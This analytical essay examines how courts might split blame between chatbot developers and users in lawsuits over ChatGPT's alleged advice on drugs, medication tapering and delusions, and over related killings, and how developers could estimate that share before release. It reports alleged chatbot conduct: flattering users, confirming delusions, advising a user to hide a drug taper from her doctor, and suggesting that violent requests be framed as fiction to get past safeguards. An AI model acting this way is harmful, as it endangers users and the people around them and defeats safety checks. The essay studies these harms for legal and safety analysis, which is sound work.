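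Nelson's parents may have a better baseline for comparison than the Raines do. Dataconomy's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT advice allegedly led to son’s overdose* (2026) reports that ChatGPT at first refused to advise Nelson on drug use and gave specific guidance only after GPT-4o arrived in 2024. Adam Raine never used ChatGPT under the old policy of refusing to discuss self-harm, but Nelson had used it since 2023, so his chat log may show what he did after a refusal. If he dropped the subject, his parents can argue that another refusal would have protected him, but if he found the information elsewhere, OpenAI has a stronger defense. The comparison is imperfect because earlier versions refused such questions only sometimes, according to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*.

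A toxicologist would also have to determine whether the alcohol and kratom would have killed him without the Xanax. If he never told ChatGPT about the alcohol, OpenAI could argue that he withheld the fact that made its advice lethal. His parents could answer that ChatGPT should have asked whether he had been drinking.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri called the situation "heartbreaking" and said the version of ChatGPT that Nelson used was no longer available. He added that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical or mental health care.

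### A pastor who stayed in his recliner

According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, became so dizzy during a sermon in June 2025 that he had to stop. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and advised him to rest in a recliner. On 13 July, hours after it allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous", he was in hospital with large blood clots in both lungs. He survived and sued in San Francisco in July 2026.

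His doctors thought the clots came from lack of movement, but also that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If he already had clots in early June, the advice to stay still can't have caused the first ones, though it may have caused more. His stronger claim might then be that ChatGPT delayed his treatment. OpenAI could respond that seeing a doctor earlier might not have helped, because the emergency crew who examined him after the sermon thought he was stable. But he allegedly kept reporting symptoms to ChatGPT for five more weeks, and a doctor who saw him during that time would have had more evidence than the crew did.

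Winters also told ChatGPT that members of his church thought he was "crazy" not to go to hospital, and it allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave". His wife is a registered nurse. These facts support a finding that he was at fault, since they gave him clear reasons to doubt ChatGPT's advice. In his favour, several doctors had dismissed his symptoms in earlier years, and he alleges that ChatGPT used his faith and his fear of disability to keep him at home.

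The effect of any fault by Winters may depend on which state's law applies. He lives in Florida, most recently led a church in North Carolina and sued in California. If he fell ill in North Carolina, OpenAI could argue for that state's rule, which generally bars negligence claims by plaintiffs who were even partly at fault, instead of California's pure comparative fault rule.

### What would a sound reply to Bowen Wan have been?

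Wan's parents have unusually full evidence because she and ChatGPT exchanged more than 270,000 messages over three years, according to 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *New York Times* investigation. Amazon had told her in November 2025 that it was cutting her job, and she needed another by mid-February to stay in the United States. She feared that lamotrigine was slowing her speech and would spoil her interviews. In January she raised the idea of reducing it with ChatGPT, which at first suggested talking to a doctor but within hours praised her for adjusting the drug herself.

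The resulting plan allegedly took her off the drug in about 25 days. EconoTimes notes that the drug's American label calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, so OpenAI could argue that the original pace was acceptable. The parents allege that ChatGPT later sped up the plan, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026).

The decision to stop the drug may matter more than the pace of withdrawal. A label can explain how to withdraw a drug without implying that a particular patient should. Wan's epilepsy doctor told the *Times* that, given her history, he would never have considered taking her off it. The baseline should therefore be a reply that advised her to stay on the drug and raise her worries about speech with him, rather than one that gave a slower schedule.

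ChatGPT had several later chances to give a sound reply. The table relies on the complaint and the reported messages, which no court has assessed.

| Stage | What ChatGPT allegedly did | A sound reply | What the parents would still have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Planned a taper to zero | Advise against stopping and suggest asking the epilepsy doctor about her speech | She would have stayed on the drug |
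| Before an appointment on 29 January | Advised her not to mention the taper | Urge her to tell the doctor | The doctor would have acted and she would have resumed the drug |
| After she lost track of time and found herself in bed | Described this as a "low-power mode" before sleep | Treat it as a possible seizure and urge her to get medical help | She would have sought help |
| After she reached zero and asked about resuming | Told her to stay at zero the next day | Tell her to contact a doctor at once about restarting | Restarting would have protected her in time |

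OpenAI responded to the Wan case much as it had to Nelson's. Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version. According to 凤凰网, he added that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations and asking for missing context. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after Wan is thought to have died.

Retiring a model afterwards doesn't change what it contributed to the harm, and the improvements in newer models may even help the parents. OpenAI already offered newer models in January 2026, so an expert could give one of them Wan's messages and see whether it advises her to stay on the drug. If it does, OpenAI could hardly argue that a sound reply was beyond the technology of the time.

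### Would she have stopped anyway?

Wan distrusted doctors, and she had her own reason to stop her medication and a deadline. OpenAI could argue that she would have stopped without ChatGPT, perhaps abruptly, which may cause more seizures, according to the label. If so, even a bad tapering plan might look like an improvement over no chatbot.

But the messages also suggest that she was unsure. She expressed worries about reducing the drug at least 158 times. This is evidence that she knew of the danger, which increases her fault if she went ahead anyway. Her repeated worries also gave ChatGPT many opportunities to change her mind, but WPXI reports that it only occasionally told her to talk to doctors and trust them.

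Her question about resuming the drug is the best evidence that she could still have been persuaded, but by then there may have been little time left. A jury could find the last reply indefensible and still doubt that a better one would have saved her. The parents may have a stronger case on causation if they rely on a reply from January, when her resolve is harder to judge but a change of course would have had weeks to work.

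The medical evidence also does not establish that reducing her medication caused her death. The medical examiner attributed the death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also kill people who take their medicine as prescribed. According to the complaint, her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14. This supports the claim that she had reduced her dose, but it does not prove that she would have lived on the full dose. Her epilepsy was severe. Before the taper, she was still having several seizures a month. If the parents relied on statistics alone, they would need to show that stopping the drug had more than doubled her risk of death over those weeks.

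### The advice to hide the plan

At the appointment on 29 January, about two weeks before her death, Wan declined a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level, and ChatGPT allegedly praised her for it. If it had urged her to be open, a doctor might have discovered the taper in time. The alleged advice therefore gave her a bad opinion and also deprived her of help from the person most likely to correct the first mistake.

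Even if she had been advised to tell the doctor, several more steps would have been needed to save her. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was an 80% chance she would have followed the advice, a 95% chance the doctor would then have told her to resume the drug, an 80% chance she would have done so, and an 80% chance this would have saved her. Multiplying these gives a 49% chance that the advice would have saved her. Although each step was likely, the parents would narrowly fail to prove that this one piece of advice caused her death. If any one of the 80% figures were 85%, the result would be 52% and they would succeed.

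They don't have to rely on one reply, though. If the wrong was the whole series of replies, the baseline replaces all of them with sound ones, which makes it more likely that at least one would have made the difference.

The advice also affects Wan's fault. Hiding a change in medication from a doctor would normally count heavily against a patient, but it should count for less if the defendant's product recommended it.

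However, the published accounts differ on whose idea it was to hide the taper. As EconoTimes describes the complaint, ChatGPT advised her before the appointment not to disclose it. 凤凰网 describes ChatGPT approving of her decision to hide it from her primary care doctor. She had also asked earlier whether she could cut her pills of another drug without telling anyone. The order of the messages should show who suggested what, but not whether she would have told the doctor if ChatGPT had given her better advice.

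The Shapley value can represent this uncertainty. Let *q* be the probability that the user would have acted alone even after a sound reply. With the invented risks used earlier and equal weights, the model's share is

(10 − 2.5*q*) / 19

This gives a share of 39% when *q* is 1 and 53% when *q* is 0, as calculated earlier, and 46% at even odds. These figures show how much the share can depend on evidence about the origin of the secrecy, but they are not estimates for Wan.

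Her capacity to judge the advice may also have changed during the taper. In mid-January she was a software engineer who had lived with epilepsy for years and knew what seizures were like. By February she was reporting trouble reading and memory gaps, which ChatGPT allegedly explained as signs of recovery. A jury could reasonably find some fault in her first decision and much less in the later ones. Her parents suggest that writing in Chinese may have made ChatGPT less likely to refuse her. If so, OpenAI's testing in other languages would matter, but a user has no reason to know that the language of her question affects the safety of the answer.

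### Do warnings change what people do?

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes lets its developer argue that the user was told to check and is at fault for not doing so. But these cases suggest that such a notice may not make users check. Moffatt did not open a link that the chatbot included in its answer. Lawyers kept citing invented cases after *Mata* made the danger well known, even though checking was their job and they risked a fine. According to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), when Nelson's mother questioned whether ChatGPT was always reliable, he allegedly replied that it had access to everything on the internet and so "had to be right".

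Winters alleges that ChatGPT's warnings faded over time. In October 2024 it told him to consult a healthcare provider about a numb thigh. By the following spring it was allegedly giving him dosing schedules for supplements without any such advice. He kept relying on ChatGPT even after the blood clots. According to the dates in the complaint, the day after he went into hospital he was discussing with ChatGPT whether to avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors recommended.

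People who heed a warning seldom get hurt or sue, so lawsuits mostly involve warnings that failed and can't show how well warnings work in general. A fair test would be to show the notice to a random subset of users and compare how many people in each group contacted a doctor.

A warning notice that prevents few injuries can still save a developer a lot of money. Suppose 1,000 people get the unsafe reply in the invented drug case. Without the notice, 600 act alone and 120 of them are injured; with it, 550 act alone and 110 are injured. Suppose too that each injury costs $100,000, and that jurors put 47% of the fault on the user without the notice and 61% with it. The developer's bill for these claims in California would then fall from $6.36 million to $4.29 million. The notice would prevent about 8% of the injuries but cut the bill by about a third.

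A specific warning at the right moment deserves more weight than a standing notice. If ChatGPT had told Wan that her lost time might have been a seizure and that she needed medical help that day, ignoring it would have been much stronger evidence of fault. The warning would also have been more likely to work. But it deserves that weight only if the chatbot does not undermine it later. If a chatbot tells a user to trust her doctor, and later tells her that the doctor is mainly avoiding risk, it is hard to call her careless for following the second piece of advice.

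## Cases in which the user harmed someone else

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had allegedly spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT over the previous months. Both estates have sued OpenAI. Soelberg is the injured person in his own estate's suit and the killer in his mother's, so his conduct has a different legal effect in each.

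### Two suits over the same deaths

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in a California state court on 11 December 2025. The bank claims that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft is also a defendant. The suit is now one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco.

Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court later that month. In her complaint, quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, she says ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. She says the deaths would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT.

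*OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit, arguing that it duplicated the state litigation. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, without deciding whether ChatGPT had caused either death. He reasoned that it might have caused one but not the other, and that knowing a user may hurt himself is different from knowing he may hurt somebody else.

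If Lyons proves her case, OpenAI can ask the jury to reduce the award for Soelberg's own fault. It can't ask for the same reduction against Adams's estate, because Adams was not responsible for what Soelberg did. OpenAI can argue instead that the killing was a superseding cause, or that Soelberg's estate should pay part of the damages. Warnings and terms of use are also a much weaker defense against Adams's estate, since Adams was not the user who saw them.

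### One calculation for two estates

In the drug case, an analyst could hold the user's conduct fixed. Doing that here would make ChatGPT's contribution zero, because a reply can't kill anyone unless somebody acts on it. The calculation therefore has to account for how ChatGPT's replies may have affected Soelberg's decision.

Suppose, with invented figures, that of every 1,000 people in his condition, 10 would kill the person they feared after the replies he received, 2 would do so after sound replies, and none would if they sought help instead of acting on the fear. The probability of necessity is then (10 − 2) / 10 = 80% for the replies and (10 − 0) / 10 = 100% for his conduct.

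For the Shapley value, the replies alone add nothing, his conduct alone adds 2 and the two together add 10. With equal weights:

- model: ½(0 + 8) = 4, or 40%
- user: ½(2 + 10) = 6, or 60%

The model's share of the blame is half its probability of necessity when two conditions hold: its replies are harmless unless the user acts on them, and nobody would be hurt if both parties behaved well. If a claimant only just proves causation, at a little over 50%, the model's share is therefore a little over 25%. Even if causation is certain, its share is only 50%.

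The calculation for the suicide has the same form, but the risks may differ, so Seeborg's two questions could get different answers. If 10 of 1,000 people would die by suicide after those replies and 6 after sound ones, the probability of necessity is 40%. Adams's estate would then prove causation and Soelberg's would not. But Soelberg may have killed himself because he had killed his mother. If so, replies that caused her death also caused his.

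Illness makes the user's share of the blame harder to determine. Mu and Najib compare what each party did with the best it could have done. If Soelberg could no longer resist his delusions, their rule assigns 8 of the 10 points to the model and leaves the other 2 unassigned.

Proximate cause also depends on which estate is suing. Lyons's account fits the uncontrollable-impulse exception in *Tate* better than the Raines' does, because she alleges that ChatGPT created much of the delusion. Her complaint describes Soelberg as "more than ready to believe" it, which OpenAI could use to argue that he was already ill. That argument would help OpenAI on causation but make Soelberg harder to blame for trusting the replies.

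Adams's estate has to address the rule on later crimes, under which it matters whether OpenAI could have foreseen this type of attack. If a man writes that his mother is trying to kill him and the chatbot agrees, the conversation shows both the danger and the likely victim. OpenAI could answer that most people with such fears never attack anyone. That is a good reason not to assume that a user will become violent, but it does less to excuse a chatbot for confirming the fear.

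Suppose each death cost $100,000, of which $60,000 was economic loss, and that a jury adopted the 40% and 60% shares for both. The table shows what the developer would pay.

| | To the son's estate | To the mother's estate |
|---|---|---|
| California | $40,000 | $76,000 |
| Florida | $0 | $100,000 |
| Any state, if the user's act is a superseding cause | $0 | $0 |

In California the developer pays the mother's estate all the economic loss and 40% of the rest. In Florida the son's estate gets nothing because he was more than 50% at fault. The $100,000 in the Florida row depends on how the state treats intentional wrongdoers.

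### What a finding of intent changes

Florida normally makes each defendant pay only for its own percentage of fault, but its comparative fault statute doesn't cover actions based on an intentional tort. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), an unknown attacker shot a man in a shop's car park. The Florida Supreme Court refused to let the businesses that had neglected security reduce their liability by assigning fault to the gunman. The legislature has since changed this rule for property owners, but the change doesn't cover chatbot developers. If a court applied the older rule to a developer, the developer would owe the full damages if the attack was foreseeable and nothing if it wasn't.

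The Restatement (Third) reaches a similar result. A defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from a particular intentional wrong must also pay the attacker's share of the damages. Otherwise, the defendant would owe less when the attack it should have prevented was more vicious.

California lets jurors compare the two. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer in a bar's car park, and the jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the customer. The appeal court held that the bar owed only 20% of the non-economic loss. Jurors who weigh intent heavily could put 90% of the fault on Soelberg, even if his causal share were 60%. The developer's share would then fall from 40% to 10%, but its payment to his mother's estate would fall only from $76,000 to $64,000, because it would still owe all of the economic loss.

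Intent in tort law doesn't require a sound mind. A man who strikes someone because he falsely believes she is poisoning him still means to strike her. One jury could therefore decide that Soelberg bore little fault for his own death because of his delusion, while another treated him as an intentional wrongdoer in his mother's death despite it. The verdicts would look inconsistent, but the first jury would be deciding how much he was to blame and the second whether he meant to harm her.

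Intent can also defeat part of a claim by the killer or his estate. In *Gray v Thames Trains* (2009), a man developed a psychiatric illness after a rail crash and later stabbed a stranger to death. The House of Lords refused to compensate him for the consequences of his sentence, although the railway companies' negligence had caused the illness. An American court need not follow that decision, but OpenAI could make a similar argument against compensating Soelberg's estate for any loss that the estate traces to the killing. The argument is harder to apply to the suicide if the same delusion caused both deaths.

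In California, some of the money the developer paid might return to it. At the 40% and 60% shares, the developer could ask the son's estate to repay $36,000 of the economic loss, and the mother's estate could claim from that same estate the $24,000 it had not received. If the son's estate had only its $40,000 award, it could not pay both in full.

These figures assume that California law governs deaths that happened in Connecticut, which OpenAI may dispute.

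### Delusion, information and silence

Claimants in these cases accuse chatbots and their developers of contributing in three ways, and each has its own baseline.

| Alleged contribution | Baseline | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a delusion | A chatbot that questions the belief or urges the user to get help | The belief would have been weaker, or aimed at nobody, and he would not have attacked |
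| Supplying information | A refusal, followed by whatever the user would have done next | He would not have found the information elsewhere, or would have done less harm without it |
| Failing to report a danger | A report to the police or a warning to the victim | The developer had a duty to act, and somebody would have stopped him in time |

The Soelberg suits mainly concern delusion. The complaints describe months of agreement tailored to his own fears, so it makes more sense to ask whether he would have found another listener who agreed as readily than whether he could have found the same replies online.

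Bloomberg Law's *AI Suicide Cases Echo Opioid Litigation Path* (2026) reports that claimants sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot encouraged a user to commit a mass shooting and then suicide. Like Soelberg, the user would be the victim in a claim over his suicide and the second wrongdoer in a claim by anyone he injured. Even in a claim over the user's own death, encouragement to attack others could be evidence of how unsafe the chatbot was.

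A chatbot can contribute to a harm in more than one way in the same conversation. A suit from November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" for his murder, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. Comparing the plan with a refusal to write it would ignore any effect ChatGPT had on her delusions. If the claimants object to the plan and to the replies that fed her delusions, the baseline should be a conversation without either.

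### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men at Florida State University and wounded at least five other people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of victim Tiru Chabba, sued both OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in May 2026. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, Martin reported for the Associated Press. Survivors have also sued, including Reese Gourley in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

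In *Complaint*, Joshi (2026) alleges all three contributions: ChatGPT amplified Ikner's delusional beliefs, answered his questions about weapons and never passed his conversations to a human reviewer. She argues that his messages, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to see that he was planning an attack.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends the company on similar grounds, arguing that Ikner could have found the information elsewhere and that someone afraid of school shootings might ask some of the same questions.

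This is a strong answer to the claim about information, at least for facts that a search would have turned up in minutes, but it does not answer the claims about delusion and silence. Reporters reviewed some 13,000 of Ikner's messages with ChatGPT, according to News From The States. Those messages may show what he did when ChatGPT refused or gave a poor answer, which would be evidence of whether he would have looked elsewhere.

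The counterfactual also depends on whose death is at issue. According to prosecutors, ChatGPT advised Ikner on when and where he would find the most people (Fortune, 2026). If he would have attacked anyway at another hour, the advice would not be a cause of the shooting, but it could be a but-for cause of Chabba's death, because Chabba might have been somewhere else. A court could dismiss that connection as a coincidence if the advice had changed only the hour and not the danger. Advice that put more people at risk is different, because that risk is what made the advice wrong to give.

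A developer might be liable to some victims of an attack and not to others. Statistics could show that attacks at busy hours are more dangerous, but not which victims would have survived at a quieter time.

Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* reports that the suit brings a battery claim against Ikner and negligence claims against OpenAI. *Merrill Crossings* also involved an intentional attacker and a careless business. If its rule applies, OpenAI could owe Chabba's family the full award even if jurors thought Ikner deserved 95% of the blame.

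Florida goes further in its own suit and accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Aiding someone's wrong generally requires knowing about it, so it would not be enough for the state to show that OpenAI carelessly missed a dangerous pattern.

### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

In September 2026 OpenAI asked the Florida court to dismiss Joshi's suit. It argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied in October, disputing another defence, that the First Amendment protects the company.

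The lack of a duty to warn is a defense only to the claim that the company failed to warn. A company can be liable for injuries that its own carelessness helped cause, even if it has no special relationship with the victim. The argument about knowledge applies more broadly, because foreseeability matters to all of the negligence claims.

American law usually doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no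 duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood.

Adams resembles the victim in *Tarasoff* because the delusions allegedly concerned her specifically. But her son's stated fear of her was not a threat to kill her, and OpenAI was not treating him. Students on a large campus are more like the unnamed children in *Thompson*, though a developer can call the police without knowing which student is in danger.

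Joshi tries to base a duty on OpenAI's founding promise to benefit "all of humanity", which she treats as a voluntary undertaking to protect the public. That promise seems too vague to support a duty to any particular person. A promise to review dangerous conversations and report serious threats would be a better basis, especially if people had relied on it.

The volume of conversations also matters. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. An automated filter flags 90 of those 100, and one in every 10,000 of the other users. Of the roughly 10,090 users flagged, fewer than 1% are planning an attack. A duty to report every flag would send police to thousands of harmless people. If human reviewers then discard 99% of the false flags and keep all the real ones, about 190 remain, and nearly half are real. The case for a duty to report is much stronger after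 a person has read the messages and judged the threat credible.

A potential victim can also warn the company herself. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on the day it first learned of the situation, but the alleged victim's lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. If she had warned OpenAI earlier, it could hardly claim that it had no way to identify her.

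### Tumbler Ridge

The Canadian suits test whether a company must alert the police once its staff have noticed a danger. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but she opened another. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). His apology shows that OpenAI regretted its decision, but it doesn't establish that the company had a legal duty to report her.

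The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI in California on 2 September, alleging that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. British Columbia sued later that month, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If they did, OpenAI can't argue that it was too hard to find one dangerous user among millions, because its staff had already found her.

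Causation is harder to prove. The right comparison is with what would have happened if OpenAI had reported her to the police in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. The claimants would need evidence of what the police would have done with the report, and whether any treatment, supervision or removal of weapons would have lasted until February. A second comparison is with what would have happened if the ban had worked. For that, the claimants would need evidence that OpenAI could have recognised her new account, and that she would not have turned to another chatbot.

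If a report would certainly have prevented the shooting, the Shapley value with equal weights assigns half the blame to OpenAI and half to the shooter, because the harm required both OpenAI's silence and her intention to attack. That is harsh on OpenAI, since few people would blame a company that failed to make a report as much as a person who murdered eight people. If a report had only a 30% chance of preventing the attack, OpenAI's share would be 15%, and the claimants would fail the but-for test. The formula matters less here than whether the developer had a duty and how much weight to give intent.

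The conversations may support a separate claim. According to CP24, *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If so, OpenAI would struggle to argue that this misuse was unforeseeable, since its own product had suggested it.

OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss the suits so that the claimants could bring them in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the suits involve local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. The argument is about where to hold the trial, but OpenAI could later use the same list to spread the blame among other institutions.

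On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs, with limited redactions and without the conversations about weapons and explosives. The logs should help show what ChatGPT contributed through its replies. A court judging the failure to report would also need OpenAI's internal records of who reviewed the first account, what they recommended and why the company did not call the police.

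## Estimating the shares before release

Nobody knows the four risks needed to calculate the Shapley value in Adam Raine's case. But a developer testing a new model can stage all four situations as often as it likes, with simulated users if not real ones. Suppose the developer in the invented drug case wants to know, before release, how much its model would contribute to a seizure and how much a user acting alone would contribute.

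### Choosing something to count

Test conversations don't cause seizures, so the developer needs a proxy that it can observe in the test and has good reason to link to the injury. One candidate is a dangerous plan for stopping the drug, as judged by a neurologist who reads the transcript without knowing which model took part.

The risk of an injury that comes about through an unsafe reply is a product of three figures:

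chance of an unsafe reply × chance that the user acts on it × chance that acting causes the injury

The first figure comes from tests of the model, the second from studies of people and the third from medical records. Developers publish far more about the first than about the other two. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with a 3 October update. The share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% in tests about psychosis and from 77% to 91% in tests about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

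Bad replies about suicide therefore fell from 23% to 9%, but estimating how many injuries this prevented requires the other two figures. Even the first figure is not a rate for ordinary use, because OpenAI built these tests around cases its models were getting wrong. It warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

### Fixing the baseline

The developer next sets the baseline, which here is a sound reply. It should write down what such a reply contains before it sees any results, or it could pick the standard that makes its model look best. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) shows how much work this can take. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop that test, partly because most earlier ones had concentrated on emergencies. Those earlier tests are less useful here, because a question about cutting down tablets rarely starts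 as an emergency.

The developer also has to decide whether to estimate the share for its product as a whole or only for the conversations where the product fails. Suppose the new model gives an unsafe reply in 5% of conversations about stopping the drug and a sound one in the rest. The average risk is then 6.7% for users who act alone (0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 20) and 1.05% for those who check with a doctor. Compared with a model that always gives sound replies, the new model has a Shapley share of about 7%. In the conversations where it gives the unsafe reply, its share is still 39%, and that is the figure that applies to a user who received one.

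To estimate that one, the developer has to produce unsafe replies on purpose, for instance by inserting one into a conversation and letting the model continue. Collecting conversations in which the model gave unsafe replies would be easier, but the users may have pushed for those replies.

### Writing the users

The developer needs to test with careful users, who call a doctor whatever the chatbot tells them, and careless users, who act alone. Each group should include stable users and users in crisis. Because people don't choose to be in crisis, the developer should test all four combinations of chatbot reply and user conduct once with stable users and once with users in crisis, and keep the two sets of results separate.

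*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) offers a template. A clinician wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns each, in which the user grows steadily more delusional and finally makes a request that could end in harm. In half of them the user states the danger openly, and in the other half the user hides it in requests that look harmless. The researchers ran the conversations with eight models and had another model score the replies from 0 (refused the harmful request) to 2 (complied fully). The average was 0.56 for open requests and 0.82 for hidden ones. Scores differed more between models, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaging 0.03 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaging 1.18. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested getting help.

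All these scores describe the model. The scripted user sends the same next message whether the model firmly refuses or warmly encourages them, so the test can measure how often a model fails but not how much its failures change what a real user does.

A second model can play the user instead and react to each reply. This is already practical on a large scale. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation with over 50,000 conversations in which simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania talked to 77 versions of various companies' models. Newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones but sometimes still struggled with fiction and role-play about suicide. To make the conversations more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. It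 also studied how the programming interfaces that most evaluators test differ from the apps that most people use. A developer should test the app, since that is what its users will get.

Each simulated user should run in two modes. In the first, the developer tells it to act alone or to call a doctor, whatever the reply says. These runs give the four risks. In the second, the simulated user decides after reading the reply, which gives an estimate of how many people act alone because the reply was unsafe. The developer can't skip the second mode, because counting these people raised the model's share in the drug case from 39% to 53%.

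### Checking the simulated users against people

A simulated user is a guess about how people behave, and the developer can check it only by comparing it with real people. The developer can't give patients dangerous advice as a test, but less risky experiments exist.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. Belief moved substantially in both directions, and a later correction could reverse the effect of the false arguments. This design is close to what the developer needs, because it varies the model's conduct and measures how people respond. The developer could adapt it by asking healthy volunteers to talk to the chatbot about an invented drug, randomly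 assigning them sound or unsafe replies, asking what they would do, and then telling them the truth.

The volunteers' answers would probably make users seem easier to lead than they are. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The quiet arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

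That is some comfort to developers, but it doesn't show that months of encouragement are harmless. The chatbot in the experiment argued against what people already thought, while the complaint in many of the lawsuits is that the chatbot agreed with the user. A small average effect can also hide large changes in a few people.

The effects of persuasion also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI shifted attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards, but only 1.9 points remained when researchers contacted participants again. An intention stated at the end of a chat therefore overstates the danger if the harm requires weeks of tapering. The immediate effect is the right one to measure when somebody could act the same evening, for example by taking a fatal mixture.

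People may also like advice without following it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) assigned participants to discuss how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity with ChatGPT, with another person or with nobody. The paper reports that neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. Deciding how much of a prize to donate is very different from deciding to stop taking a drug, but the study includes a group with no chatbot, which is a baseline the developer can't simulate just by running its model.

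*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. The researchers assigned 981 people to nine combinations of chatbot and conversation topic, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused the drop. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with a maximum of about 28, so the results are a poor guide to someone who used a chatbot as heavily as Bowen Wan did.

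### Does the user or the chatbot lead?

Logs of real conversations cover the heavy use that trials miss. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In the moderate and severe cases, users mostly asked for validation, received it and built on it, and the distortion usually grew during the conversation.

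Counting who asked isn't enough to put most of the responsibility on users. A user who builds on an answer depends on the chatbot having given it, and the count doesn't measure what the user would have believed after a different reply.

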